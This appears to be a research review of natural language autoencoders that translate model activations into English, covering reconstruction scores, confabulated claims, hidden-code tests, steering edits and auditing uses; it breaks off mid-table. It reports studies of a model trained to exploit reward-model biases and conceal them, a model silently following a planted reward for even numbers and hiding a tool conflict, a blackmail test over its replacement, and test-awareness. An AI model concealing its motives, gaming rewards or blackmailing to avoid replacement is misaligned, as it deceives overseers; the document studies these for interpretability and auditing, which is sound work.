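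After the warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeat three steps:

1. Take a batch of activations and have the verbalizer write several explanations of each.
2. Have the reconstructor rebuild each activation from its explanations, and adjust the reconstructor slightly to reduce the error.
3. Reward the verbalizer according to how small the error was, so that it becomes more likely to write the explanations that worked best.

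Both updates aim to reduce the same loss, where *h* is the original activation and ĥ is the reconstruction:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The error signal can't pass back through the verbalizer's choice of words, so the verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning. Its reward is the negative logarithm of the error, minus a penalty that grows as its writing drifts from the warm-start style.

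The loss does not require the explanations to be readable English. In some early runs without the warm start, the explanations degenerated into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving.

### What the reconstruction score measures

The researchers report reconstruction quality as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE), which compares the loss with the error from always guessing the mean activation, h̄:

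FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.50 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. A score of 0 means the reconstructions are no better than guessing the mean, and 1 means they are perfect. The FVE is usually 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. It rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so gains slow as training continues. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on sixteen high-end chips.

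A score of 0.7 is hard to judge without a comparison. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) provides one for the smaller model Qwen3-8B. A reconstructor trained to use only the last 12 tokens of the source text, with no explanation, reached 0.64. This number doesn't carry over directly to Claude, but it suggests that an NLA could score quite well by conveying a few recent words.

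Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that an NLA can't copy its whole input, because explanations are under 500 tokens and the training texts are longer. But they find that explanations sometimes quote sentences from the input, and Bazzani and Mossing's result means that an NLA wouldn't need to copy much to get a respectable score.

Chalnev independently developed a very similar method, described in the post *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, but was more doubtful about it. Chalnev's descriptions of Qwen3-8B activations were specific enough for the reconstructor to pick the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases. But one description of a text about Alice giving apples to Bob said that Sarah was giving away marbles. In an arithmetic test with two-digit answers, a linear probe could always read the answer's first digit from the activation, while the description included that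 digit only 52% of the time. So a description can identify an activation while omitting information the activation clearly encodes.

### Tasks with known answers

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five tasks in which they expected an activation to encode a particular fact, and checked whether a grader could recover the fact from the explanations. In one task, the model reads roughly 30 multiple-choice questions, each with one option marked. The marked options are either all correct or all wrong, and the grader has to work out which.

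Scores on all five tasks rose during training for the three Claude models tested, though sometimes only slightly. The Opus 4.6 score on a classification task, for example, went from 83% to 86%. The Opus NLA had a lower FVE than the NLAs for two smaller Claude models but did best on four of the five tasks, so FVE isn't a reliable way to compare NLAs for different models.

The researchers acknowledge that a language model reading the original text would probably do well on all these tasks. The scores can therefore show that training improves an NLA, but not that an NLA reveals anything beyond the transcript.

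Bazzani and Mossing looked for facts that the target model could not report from the text. They asked Qwen3-8B for a writer's age group, a writer's native language or the period in which a book was written, after removing documents that gave the answer away. Qwen received either the document or NLA explanations of a few of its own activations on that document. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question, it did better with the explanations. This is good evidence that an NLA can reveal information that the target model has but doesn't report when asked. But the clues are still in the text, and Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when it read the text alone. An auditor who can use a stronger model than the target might not need the NLA for such facts.

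Longer training didn't always help. Every score in Bazzani and Mossing's study rose during the first 100 training steps. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but the score for dating books fell, and so did a score for naming a plausible method behind a mental calculation. The researchers suggest that details useful for reconstruction can displace details useful to an auditor.

### Looking for hidden codes

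A verbalizer could also raise its score by hiding information in its choice of words or the order of its passages. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues altered the explanations before giving them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their passages and translating them into French each lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Compressing an explanation to two or three sentences or removing its contradictions lowered FVE much more, but these changes also remove content.

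This is strong evidence against a code that depends on exact wording, but it doesn't rule out a private code at the level of meaning. If a pair consistently used "left" to mean right, a French translation would contain "gauche", and the reconstructor would probably still recover the correct activation. Denamganaï's relabeling result covers this kind of error, and *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports private codes in pairs trained on small artificial tasks.

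### Which claims are false

Many of the explanations' claims about the input are wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to split Opus 4.6 explanations into separate claims and check them against the source text. Claims about general themes were more often true than claims about details, and false claims were usually still related to the text's subject. One explanation of a text about Korean historical records, for example, named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

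The researchers then deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim worsened it more if the claim was related to the text. Both patterns were noisy, so the researchers consider the reconstructor a weak check on any single claim.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, think even this overstates what the reconstructor does. It may respond only to how close a claim's wording is to the subject of the text, and true claims are closest on average. They also argue that if false claims really made reconstruction worse, training should have made them rarer.

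Repetition is a more useful sign that a claim is true. The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims appearing in several explanations were more likely to be true. This makes sense because neighboring activations share much of their context, while a random invention is unlikely to occur twice. However, a systematic mistake could recur at every token.

One can also train directly against false claims. In the last 50 training steps, Bazzani and Mossing added a reward from a Claude judge that checked each explanation against the source text and several possible continuations. This substantially raised the share of accurate claims. When they used such a reward throughout training, the explanations made fewer false claims but became vague. Claims about the model's inner state did not affect the reward, because the judge could not check them. The improvement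 was therefore measured only on claims that an auditor could check herself, as were the results about deletion and repetition.

### Corroboration by other methods

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for other evidence to support claims about what a model was doing. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the explanations described the user as Russian long before the model wrote any Russian. In five conversations that each ended in a different language, the explanations repeatedly mentioned that language well before the switch and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

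The explanations appeared to show a model fixated on the user's "real" language, so the researchers suspected a fault in the training data. They then found training examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. This confirmed their suspicion but didn't verify what any particular activation meant.

In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Opus had to use the tool, but it reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that Opus had worked out the answer in advance and used that instead of the tool's result. To check this, the researchers made an *attribution graph*, which estimates how much different internal features contributed to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active when the model read the problem, and it influenced the answer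 more than a feature for the tool's 92.

The explanations also referred to deception, but only at the token where Opus gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that Opus had registered the discrepancy, since nothing earlier indicated a plan to deceive. The attribution graph supports the account of where the number came from but doesn't test this interpretation.

Several researchers from the NLA project later reexamined its published cases in *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026). They found that a Claude Opus model could guess the cause in each case from a description of the behavior alone. The NLA explanations led the researchers to causes that other evidence supported, but the cases don't show that an investigator would have missed those causes without an NLA.

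### Editing an explanation to change behavior

Because the reconstructor turns English into activations, a researcher can edit an explanation and test what the edit does to the target model. The "rabbit" couplet was one such test. Opus 4.6 had read the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation at the line break, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and calculated

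Δ = AR(edited explanation) − AR(original explanation)

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

AR is the reconstructor, *h* is the model's real activation at the line break, and α sets the strength of the change. Subtracting one reconstruction from the other cancels the errors they share. With α at 0.5 or above, "mouse" and "house" replaced "rabbit" as the usual endings.

The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers replaced the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited explanation, Opus didn't change its rhyme at all. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where an earlier study had found the planning. The researchers suggest that in Opus the plan may matter more at another layer or be spread over several tokens.

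The successful edits may also have worked for a simpler reason. The edited explanation contained the word "mouse", so the added vector may have made Opus more likely to write "mouse" in general, without changing any plan.

The second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Opus for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers. Opus almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the reward line, it always gave an odd number. The explanations described even numbers as earning a reward.

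The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in these explanations and added the resulting vector to the activation at a single token in the system prompt. They averaged the vector over five explanations and repeated the experiment ten times. Opus gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than with a random vector. It always answered with a number.

This is stronger evidence because the edit didn't contain the new answer. To choose an odd number after reading "even numbers earn a penalty", the model has to use the information. The result also counts against a swapped code, because if the pair had exchanged the meanings of "reward" and "penalty", swapping the words would have moved the answers in the opposite direction to what the English predicts.

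The edit may have only weakened the reward information, not conveyed a penalty. Either would have had the same effect, because the user had asked for an odd number. A random vector doesn't control for this. One could test it by having the user ask for an even number, so that only a real penalty would give Opus a reason to answer with an odd one.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the explanation captured a belief that came before the model's choice. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice but argue that the state could equally be a representation of the task instructions or a disposition toward certain outputs. The behavior is also fragile. The size of the reward in the prompt strongly affected how often Opus gave even numbers, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the setup through Anthropic's public interface.

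### Whether Claude suspected a test

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves well only because it knows it is being tested. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But an NLA explanation of its activations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

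Nobody can check directly whether Opus believed this, so the researchers changed conditions that should make the belief stronger or weaker and tested whether the NLA's readings shifted in the expected direction.

To classify a transcript, the researchers chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses and had a language model grade the explanation at each one. They counted the transcript as "aware" if at least one explanation referred to a test. Two of the researchers also graded 186 explanations by hand, and the language model's grades matched theirs 97% of the time.

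The first comparison was between real use and 16 tests, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. The NLA flagged two of 50 real coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing tests. The researchers treated this 4% as an approximate noise level. The rate was above 5% on 10 of the 16 tests, and on 7 of those 10 Opus never mentioned being tested. Anthropic's summary gives rates of 26% for SWE-bench Verified (a set of programming problems), 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, and less than 1% for ordinary conversations with users who had agreed to share their data.

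In the second manipulation, the researchers made a vector from the difference between activations on a prompt announcing a test and those on a matched prompt. Adding it to Opus's activations raised the NLA readings on all six tests they tried, and subtracting it lowered them. The readings changed this way even on tests where Opus never mentioned a suspicion.

Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven tests to look more realistic. One chemistry question with four lettered options became a message that began "Hey, I ran an NMR on a compound I just synthesized in lab". The readings stayed the same or fell on all eleven tests, though several of the differences were too small to distinguish from noise.

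All three results went in the predicted direction, so the readings track something that differs between tests and ordinary use. But Šekrst and Geld point out that a state encoding how artificial a prompt looks, or whether it is formatted like a benchmark, would respond in the same way as a belief about being tested.

The grading makes this a serious possibility. The researchers list "Consistent with swebench task format" and "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as examples of awareness (GPQA is a set of hard science questions). A model can recognize the style of a question without concluding that someone is testing it, just as a tutor can recognize an exam question pasted into a student's email. Rewriting the question as a casual message removes both the style and any reason for suspicion. Comparing real requests that look like benchmark questions with tests that look like real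 requests would better distinguish recognizing the style from suspecting a test.

The second manipulation has a different weakness, which is that it adds information about testing to the activations the NLA then reads. We already know from the injected "pirate" direction that a verbalizer can detect such an addition, so an increase in the readings is little evidence that Opus was suspicious to begin with. The decrease is more informative, because it shows that the original readings depended on something the vector could cancel.

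Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only a directional relation, so a reading of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time. The totals also depend heavily on the rule that one explanation in 50 is enough to count a transcript as aware. If each explanation had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 39% of transcripts (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) would count as aware. With a 0.1% chance, about 5% would. The researchers recommend using the readings only to compare tests or conditions.

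The method can also miss suspicions. On the blackmail test, the NLA detected awareness less often than Opus expressed it in writing. Sampling 50 tokens from a response of several thousand can easily miss the relevant passage, but the suspicion was absent even from explanations at tokens next to where Opus wrote it. Explanations without signs of awareness are therefore weak evidence that a model didn't suspect a test.

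### The hidden-objective audit

The audit used a model whose hidden behavior the researchers already knew. An earlier project had trained a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of *reward models*, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught the variant to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because, according to the study, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain it.

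An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 could talk to the model and use tools. To win, it had to discover that the model knew its odd behaviors exploited biases in reward models. Finding the behaviors wasn't enough. According to Anthropic's summary, agents with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the model's training data. Agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for reading activations. In earlier work, success had depended on access to the training data.

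In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then ran the NLA on the response. Some explanations described the behavior as a case of known reward model biases, and explanations from other prompts named the Oxford study. Because the researchers had put this knowledge into the model, the explanations can be compared with a record of it, which isn't possible for a suspicion of being tested.

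The NLA's own training texts didn't include the documents about the study, but the verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained that knowledge. Its explanations could have come from those weights rather than from the activations, just as the PersonaQA verbalizers produced facts that only they had learned. One result suggests that the activations mattered. Explanations from an NLA trained at a later layer mentioned specific habits but not reward models, and earlier work had also found no features for reward model bias at later layers. Giving the successful verbalizer activations from an ordinary copy of Haiku 3.5 would be a more direct check.

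Which of the two models recalled the study may not matter much for this audit, because both had learned it from the same training, but it does matter if the auditor wants to know whether the motive was active when the model wrote a particular recipe.

The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of habits that agents found. When agents could search only the documents from the model's first stage of training, they often found the Oxford study almost at once, and the NLA gave no further advantage. The researchers had changed the grading rules from an earlier version of the audit because they gave too little credit for evidence from inside the model. They tuned the new grader on 22 reports that two of them had graded by hand, then kept it fixed for all the results.

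### Causes of ordinary behavior

Karvonen and colleagues tested NLAs on behavior that nobody had planted. They searched for surprising responses from Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-8B, edited the prompts and measured which edits changed the behavior. In one case, Gemma was wrong in 26 of 30 responses about the range of a function whose parameters were named `max` and `min`. After the researchers renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, it was wrong in 1 of 30.

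An agent then read the original conversation and predicted whether a given edit would change the behavior. Agents that could also use an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder did no better than agents that had only the conversation. The NLA helped in some cases, including the one with the function, but in others it left out the relevant information or misled the agent.

The explanations usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior but almost never connected the two. Among the edits that changed the behavior, the NLA explicitly described the cause in only 0.6% of cases. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted secrets are easier to find because they show up as ideas that appear nowhere in the prompt. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually in the prompt, so mentioning it doesn't show that it mattered.

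Karvonen and colleagues could test only behaviors whose causes a change to the prompt could reveal, and many of these were simple mistakes. More complex behavior, such as writing code to fool a grader, might leave clearer traces in the activations. In a blog post about the study, they still advise treating any causal claim based on these tools as only suggestive, including claims that sound like plain descriptions of a belief. For example, "The model viewed the permissions bypass as legitimate" is reassuring only if the model would otherwise have refrained from the bypass, and reading its activations doesn't test that.

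## Explanations that rebuild the activation and are still false

Michael Zhang and Alex Turner trained a natural language autoencoder that started from deliberately false descriptions, to test whether training for reconstruction would correct them. It mostly didn't. Their autoencoder rebuilt activations almost as well as a normal one (an FVE of 0.68 against 0.70), but a language model judge rated only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one.

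### Starting from false descriptions

Zhang and Turner used Anthropic's released code and the model Qwen2.5-7B. They changed only Claude's guesses about each text, which the verbalizer learns to imitate during the warm start.

In the simplest experiment, every guess ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", after the Roman senator Cato. The verbalizer learned to add this sentence to every explanation, but reinforcement learning removed it from all of them in fewer than 100 steps. Explanations were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that never varies gives the reconstructor no information about the activation. In a second experiment, Claude used metaphors to work a love of Carthage into its guesses, which made it harder to remove. Mentions of Carthage still fell to 9% of explanations within 100 steps and 0.6% within 200. At the end, 2 explanations in 1,000 mentioned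 it, and one of those was describing a graduate profile from Carthage College.

Reconstruction training removes material that doesn't help to rebuild the activation. But a false claim can vary with the text and so help to identify the activation, in which case the training has no reason to remove it.

For the main experiment, Zhang and Turner told Claude to find the most important features of each text and then write something related but false. One text advertised a workshop on *arpilleras*, a Latin American textile art. Claude wrote that the art came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages and that the advertisement listed silk, glue, scissors and plastic as materials. But it correctly quoted the last word of the text, "wheat", as it did the last word of almost every text.

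| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the claims were plausible, meaning true of the text, using 1,000 texts that were not in the training data. Zhang and Turner avoid calling the claims true or false of the model's computation, because nobody has ground truth for that.

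Reinforcement learning made the normal autoencoder's explanations less accurate while improving its reconstructions. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found the same trend when they repeated the recipe on three open models. They built an index from the share of claims that the source text contradicted or didn't support and the number of writing defects. This index rose with FVE (correlations of 0.78, 0.90 and 0.96), whereas the share of false claims had stayed flat in the Claude autoencoders. When Lek and colleagues checked Anthropic's released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, 92.6% of its claims failed, which is close to Zhang and Turner's figure, although the judges and texts differed.

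Zhang and Turner suggest two reasons why false explanations might reconstruct activations so well. The first is that the reconstruction depends mostly on a few true words. Even the false-start explanations usually got the last token right, and earlier work had found that removing the paragraph about the last token ruined the reconstruction, while removing the other two paragraphs barely affected it. Zhang and Turner also trained an autoencoder whose warm start contained only the last-token paragraph, and it reached an FVE of 0.67.

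Alternatively, the claims could be false in a predictable way. If texts about Latin American textiles reliably lead to claims about Portuguese fishing villages, the reconstructor can learn the connection. Zhang and Turner compare this to *subliminal learning*, in which a language model picks up another model's favorite animal by training on numbers the other model generated.

If the reconstructor gets all its information from the last paragraph, an auditor can read that paragraph and ignore the rest. If the false claims also carry information, a good score gives her no reason to take any sentence literally. The last-paragraph experiment favors the first possibility but doesn't rule out the second. Deleting the last paragraph from the false-start explanations and measuring what the reconstructor can still recover would help distinguish the two.

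The experiment used one fairly old 7-billion-parameter model and 20,000 documents, whereas Anthropic used 100,000 documents and reached an FVE of 0.75. Larger models may do better. In Anthropic's evaluation of its autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were accurate, compared with 28% of claims about named things and 24% of claims about other details. But that autoencoder's FVE was 0.61, lower than either autoencoder's in the table, so FVE is a poor guide to which autoencoder's claims to believe.

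### Why a reconstruction score can't detect a relabeling

The false start lowered FVE by 0.02, but Denamganaï proves that a score wouldn't always expose false explanations, no matter how precise it was.

Let *V* be the verbalizer and *R* the reconstructor, so that *R*(*V*(h)) is the reconstruction of the activation *h*. Let σ be a *relabeling*, a rule that replaces every possible explanation with another one and never merges two into the same text. Because nothing merges, an inverse rule σ⁻¹ can undo it. Now build a new pair:

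V′(h) = σ(V(h)) and R′(z) = R(σ⁻¹(z))

The new verbalizer relabels whatever the old one would have written, and the new reconstructor undoes the relabeling before it reads. Its reconstruction of *h* is

R′(V′(h)) = R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

This reconstruction is identical to the old one, so the mean squared error, the FVE and any other score that depends only on activations and their reconstructions are the same for both pairs. If the verbalizer chooses its words partly at random, each relabeled text appears exactly as often as the text it replaces would have, so the averages don't change either.

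For example, let σ swap the words "trademark" and "copyright" wherever they appear. When a conversation is about trademark compliance, the original verbalizer writes "The user asks about trademark compliance" and the new one writes "The user asks about copyright compliance". The new reconstructor turns "copyright" back into "trademark" and produces the same reconstruction as before, so an FVE of 0.70 stays at 0.70. But an auditor who reads the explanations as English will be wrong about every conversation on either subject.

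Denamganaï also proves that an auditor who reads relabeled explanations as ordinary English learns exactly as much as she would by misreading the originals according to σ. What she can learn therefore depends on whether she and the autoencoder use words in the same way, and the reconstruction score contains no information about that.

The proof shows that such pairs exist, but not that training produces them. Among autoencoders trained in practice, better reconstruction could still tend to go with more accurate explanations. Training usually also penalizes the verbalizer for drifting from its warm-start style. This penalty depends on the wording, so a relabeling would change it. But the penalty keeps the verbalizer close to where it started, which helps an auditor only if the warm start used words accurately.

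The proof also covers only explanations that the verbalizer wrote. If someone else writes a sentence about trademarks in ordinary English, the new reconstructor will turn it into an activation about copyright. Testing the reconstructor on edited explanations and text from other sources can therefore expose a relabeling that the ordinary score can't.

### Picking the true account from a lineup

Denamganaï then measured how much a reader can learn from the explanations of two autoencoders that Anthropic released, for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B. The test works like a police lineup:

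1. Take an activation from near the end of a real chatbot conversation and have the verbalizer explain it.
2. Have a language model read the conversation and write a short, true account of one aspect of it, such as the topic or what the user asked for.
3. Have the same model write up to eight *rivals* by changing one or two claims in that account. In one case, a "reality-shifting adventure" became a "time-traveling adventure".
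4. Give a reader the explanation and the accounts, without the conversation. The score is the share of rivals that the reader ranks below the true account, and guessing gives 0.5.

Two filters checked that the rivals were false. First, any content words a rival introduced had to be absent from the conversation. Second, a judge with the transcript had to prefer the true account to the rival in both reading orders. The second filter had to test both orders because, when shown two true accounts in both orders, the judge picked the same one only 28% of the time.

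A reader might also do well without any evidence, since an edited sentence can sound slightly off. Denamganaï therefore repeated each test with the explanation of a different conversation. The score with this shuffled evidence is the *floor*, and the result of the test is the share of the distance from the floor to a perfect score that the right evidence covers:

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

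A language model reading Qwen's explanations scored 0.615, with a floor of 0.563. Its gain was 0.052 / 0.437, or about 12%.

For comparison, Denamganaï built easier lineups in which the wrong accounts were true descriptions of other conversations. These easier lineups test *identification*, meaning whether the reader can tell which conversation an explanation belongs to. The lineups with close rivals test *discrimination*, meaning whether the reader can tell what is true of that conversation. The table shows gains for Qwen over 96 conversations. In the last column, a paraphrase replaces the true account, so the reader can't pick it out by recognizing its wording.

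| Reader | Evidence | Identification | Discrimination | Discrimination, true account paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | transcript | 94.7% | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Language model | explanation | 73.3% | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| The autoencoder's own reconstructor | explanation | 58.4% | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Linear probe | activation | 73.6% | 17.3% | 4.9% |

(The reconstructor acts as a reader by turning the explanation and each account into vectors and comparing their directions. The probe predicts a numerical summary of the transcript from the activation and compares it with a summary of each account.)

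The explanations usually contain enough information to identify the right conversation, but not enough to reject a slightly false description of it. When a paraphrase replaced the true account, the gains of the reconstructor and the probe were too small to distinguish from zero. Gemma's explanations were about twice as useful to the language model, which gained 26% on the original accounts and 25% on the paraphrases.

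This pattern makes sense because the training reward compares a reconstruction with one activation and doesn't require the explanation to rule out a near miss. Two explanations that differ in one claim are almost the same text, so the reconstructor gives them almost the same vector. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* tested this on an autoencoder by reversing one claim at a time and measuring how far the reconstruction score fell, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. According to Denamganaï, who used the same released Qwen autoencoder, the score fell by at least 0.05 for only about 2% of the main claims.

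When Denamganaï added a nonsense word, "zorblax", to the true accounts and mentioned it in the evidence, the language model scored 0.976, so the problem isn't that the model reads poorly. A private code isn't the main problem either, because Gemma's reconstructor recovered as much from Qwen's explanations as Qwen's own reconstructor did.

It is less clear how much of the failure to blame on the verbalizer, because the probe, which reads the activation directly, also did poorly. The probe's method doesn't explain its poor result, since the same comparison using the transcript's exact summary gained 81% on the original accounts and 60% on the paraphrases. A single activation near the end of a long conversation may not hold many of the details that separate the accounts, at least in a form that a linear probe can read. If those details are missing from the activation, an explanation can't report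 them. Whatever the reason, the low gains show that an auditor learns little from these explanations.

The test's design also partly guarantees the near-perfect result for the transcript, because a judge with the transcript chose the rivals. But a much smaller model, which only checks whether one text follows from another, gained 63% from the transcript and 7% from the explanations, and the 7% gain was not statistically significant.

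A reader can answer these questions from the transcript without an autoencoder. The model computes the activation from the transcript, and the verbalizer receives only the activation, so an explanation can't contain more information about the conversation than the transcript does. Denamganaï argues that these are the easy cases. An autoencoder that fails on claims anyone can check provides no evidence that it will succeed on claims about the model's own processing.

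### A hint that changed the answer

Denamganaï also tested one claim about processing, using a task adapted from earlier work on whether models report using hints. Qwen answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter and no written reasoning. Each question appeared once without a hint and then with four kinds of hint, such as a professor's opinion or a grading function that the model supposedly wasn't meant to see.

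Suppose Qwen answers B without a hint, but switches to D when given the hint that a professor favors D. In the matching control, the hint is that the professor favors B, and Qwen answers B as it did without the hint. In both transcripts, Qwen sees a hint naming a letter and then answers with that letter. The reader had to choose between "the hint drove the answer" and "the answer is the model's own", but only the run without the hint distinguishes the two cases, and no reader saw that run.

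Denamganaï controlled for one way to guess whether a hint had changed the model's answer without any information about the model. Hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, while control hints pointed to the model's own answer, which was usually right. A reader who knew the subject could therefore name the hint as the cause whenever the hint was wrong, and this rule scored 0.82 on a set of general-knowledge questions. The fairer comparison uses only hints that point to wrong options and weights the two groups so that the rule scores 0.5.

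A linear probe on the activation just before the answer letter could tell the two cases apart. Its AUC for Qwen was 0.73 on general-knowledge questions and 0.72 on questions about hazardous subjects; for Gemma, it was 0.87 and 0.76. But none of the explanations at that position, 465 for Qwen and 630 for Gemma, mentioned a hint. They described the question, its topic and the fact that an answer was due. No reader of the explanations gained more than 8%. Answers from an activation oracle, tested on Gemma, helped no more.

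The probe scores are probably a little high, because Denamganaï chose the best of nine positions for Qwen. They don't show that the activation encodes the thought "the hint caused my answer". The probe might detect something simpler, such as a remaining preference for another option. It isn't just detecting hard questions, since it reached 0.84 on a subset where the same questions appeared in both groups. A faithful explanation of such an activation might not name the cause, but ideally it would include some sign of the conflict or the hint.

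At the last token of the hint, the explanations did describe its content, and did so equally whether or not the hint changed the answer. An auditor who read "an expert's opinion favors D" there would be right that the model had registered the hint, but would have no evidence that the hint affected the answer. The result covers only short answers without written reasoning. Explanations at other positions, or of a model that reasons before it answers, might reveal more.

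### Identifying an activation is not describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that this gap arises because the reconstructor only needs a sentence to identify which activation to rebuild, not to explain what that activation does.

An explanation might have two parts. The first lists words that activate the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second claims that the model is choosing a gentler way to deliver bad news. The list identifies the state and may give the reconstructor everything it needs, so deleting the claim about the state's role might leave the reconstruction just as good. Replacing that claim with one that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only by as much as the new words moved the reconstructed vector. An intervention could distinguish between the two claims, because if the state softens bad news, suppressing it should make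 the model blunter.

A true description can identify an activation without explaining anything. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, Claude had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers replaced an internal feature for Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". Šekrst and Geld consider two descriptions of the original activation, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State". A reconstructor that recovered only the idea of Texas would score them equally. Both are true, but only the first explains how the model got from Dallas to Austin. Checking every claim against the facts would therefore remove confabulations, but it wouldn't guarantee that the remaining claims explain what the model did.

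The argument applies most clearly when the descriptive part adds nothing to the reconstruction, and Šekrst and Geld concede that it often adds something. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in an explanation, the reconstruction shifted enough to change Claude's answers. Šekrst and Geld reply that the word had this effect because it pointed to a different region of activation space, and that a false word pointing to the same region would have scored as well.

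That is correct about the score, but a reconstructor doesn't map words to regions arbitrarily. It starts as a copy of a language model that has already learned how people use "reward" and "penalty", which is some reason to expect those words to keep their ordinary meanings in an explanation. The false-start experiment weakens this reason, because its reconstructor also started as a copy of a language model and still learned to rebuild activations from descriptions that were almost entirely false.

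Šekrst and Geld propose that autoencoders output identifying and descriptive claims in separate fields, so that readers can see which ones the reconstruction score supports. They would label each descriptive claim a hypothesis until it passes a test. To test a claim, a researcher first edits it and checks whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score never supported the claim. If it does, the researcher can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation and check whether behavior changes as the claim predicts. For claims that nobody can test, Šekrst and Geld would assume an error rate at least as high as the rate for claims about the text. This is a cautious default, since nobody has measured whether claims about processing are more or less accurate.

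### Training on a distribution of activations

Lek and colleagues tried to reduce confabulation by changing the training reward. They point out that the usual reward can miss useful information even with a perfect reconstructor.

An explanation is usually compatible with many activations, and the reconstructor has to give one answer for all of them. Scale every activation *H* and every reconstruction *u* to length 1, as the released code does. The squared error is then

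‖H − u‖² = 2 − 2 H·u

Averaged over all the activations that fit the explanation, the error of a reconstruction u is 2 − 2 μ·u, where μ is the mean of those activations. The best reconstruction points in the direction of μ and has an average error of 2 − 2‖μ‖. So the reward depends only on the mean, and adding information to an explanation does not raise the reward if the mean stays the same.

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The word "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities. But right and left average to zero, and so do all four directions, so the best achievable error is 2 with or without the word, and the verbalizer isn't rewarded for writing it.

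In the new method, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives the explanation and a noisy copy of the activation, and has to remove the noise. Suppose the true activation is (1, 0), pointing right, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6 in each direction, and the noisy copy is (0.55, 0.50). From the copy alone, "right" has a probability of 51% and "up" 44%. The best estimate lies between them, at about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. If the explanation contains the word "horizontal", "up" is ruled out and the best estimate moves to (0.91, 0). The error falls to 0.01, so the word now earns a reward.

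Flow-NLA adds up the errors over a wide range of noise levels. The explanation makes no difference when there is hardly any noise, because the answer can be read from the copy. With nothing but noise, the task is the same as before and only the mean matters. In the example, "horizontal" improves the average total by about log 2, or 0.69 nats, which is the information gained by ruling out two of four equally likely options.

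Lek and colleagues trained both kinds of autoencoder on three models. One language model judge checked the explanations' claims against the source text, and another counted writing defects such as contradictions and repetition. A third used only the explanation to answer questions, including ones about the text's topic, sentiment and grammar, and whether the target model would answer a user, refuse, or ask for clarification.

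| Target model | Training | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per explanation | Questions about the text | Predicting the response (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | standard | 83.7% | 1.63 | 79.7% | 74.9% |
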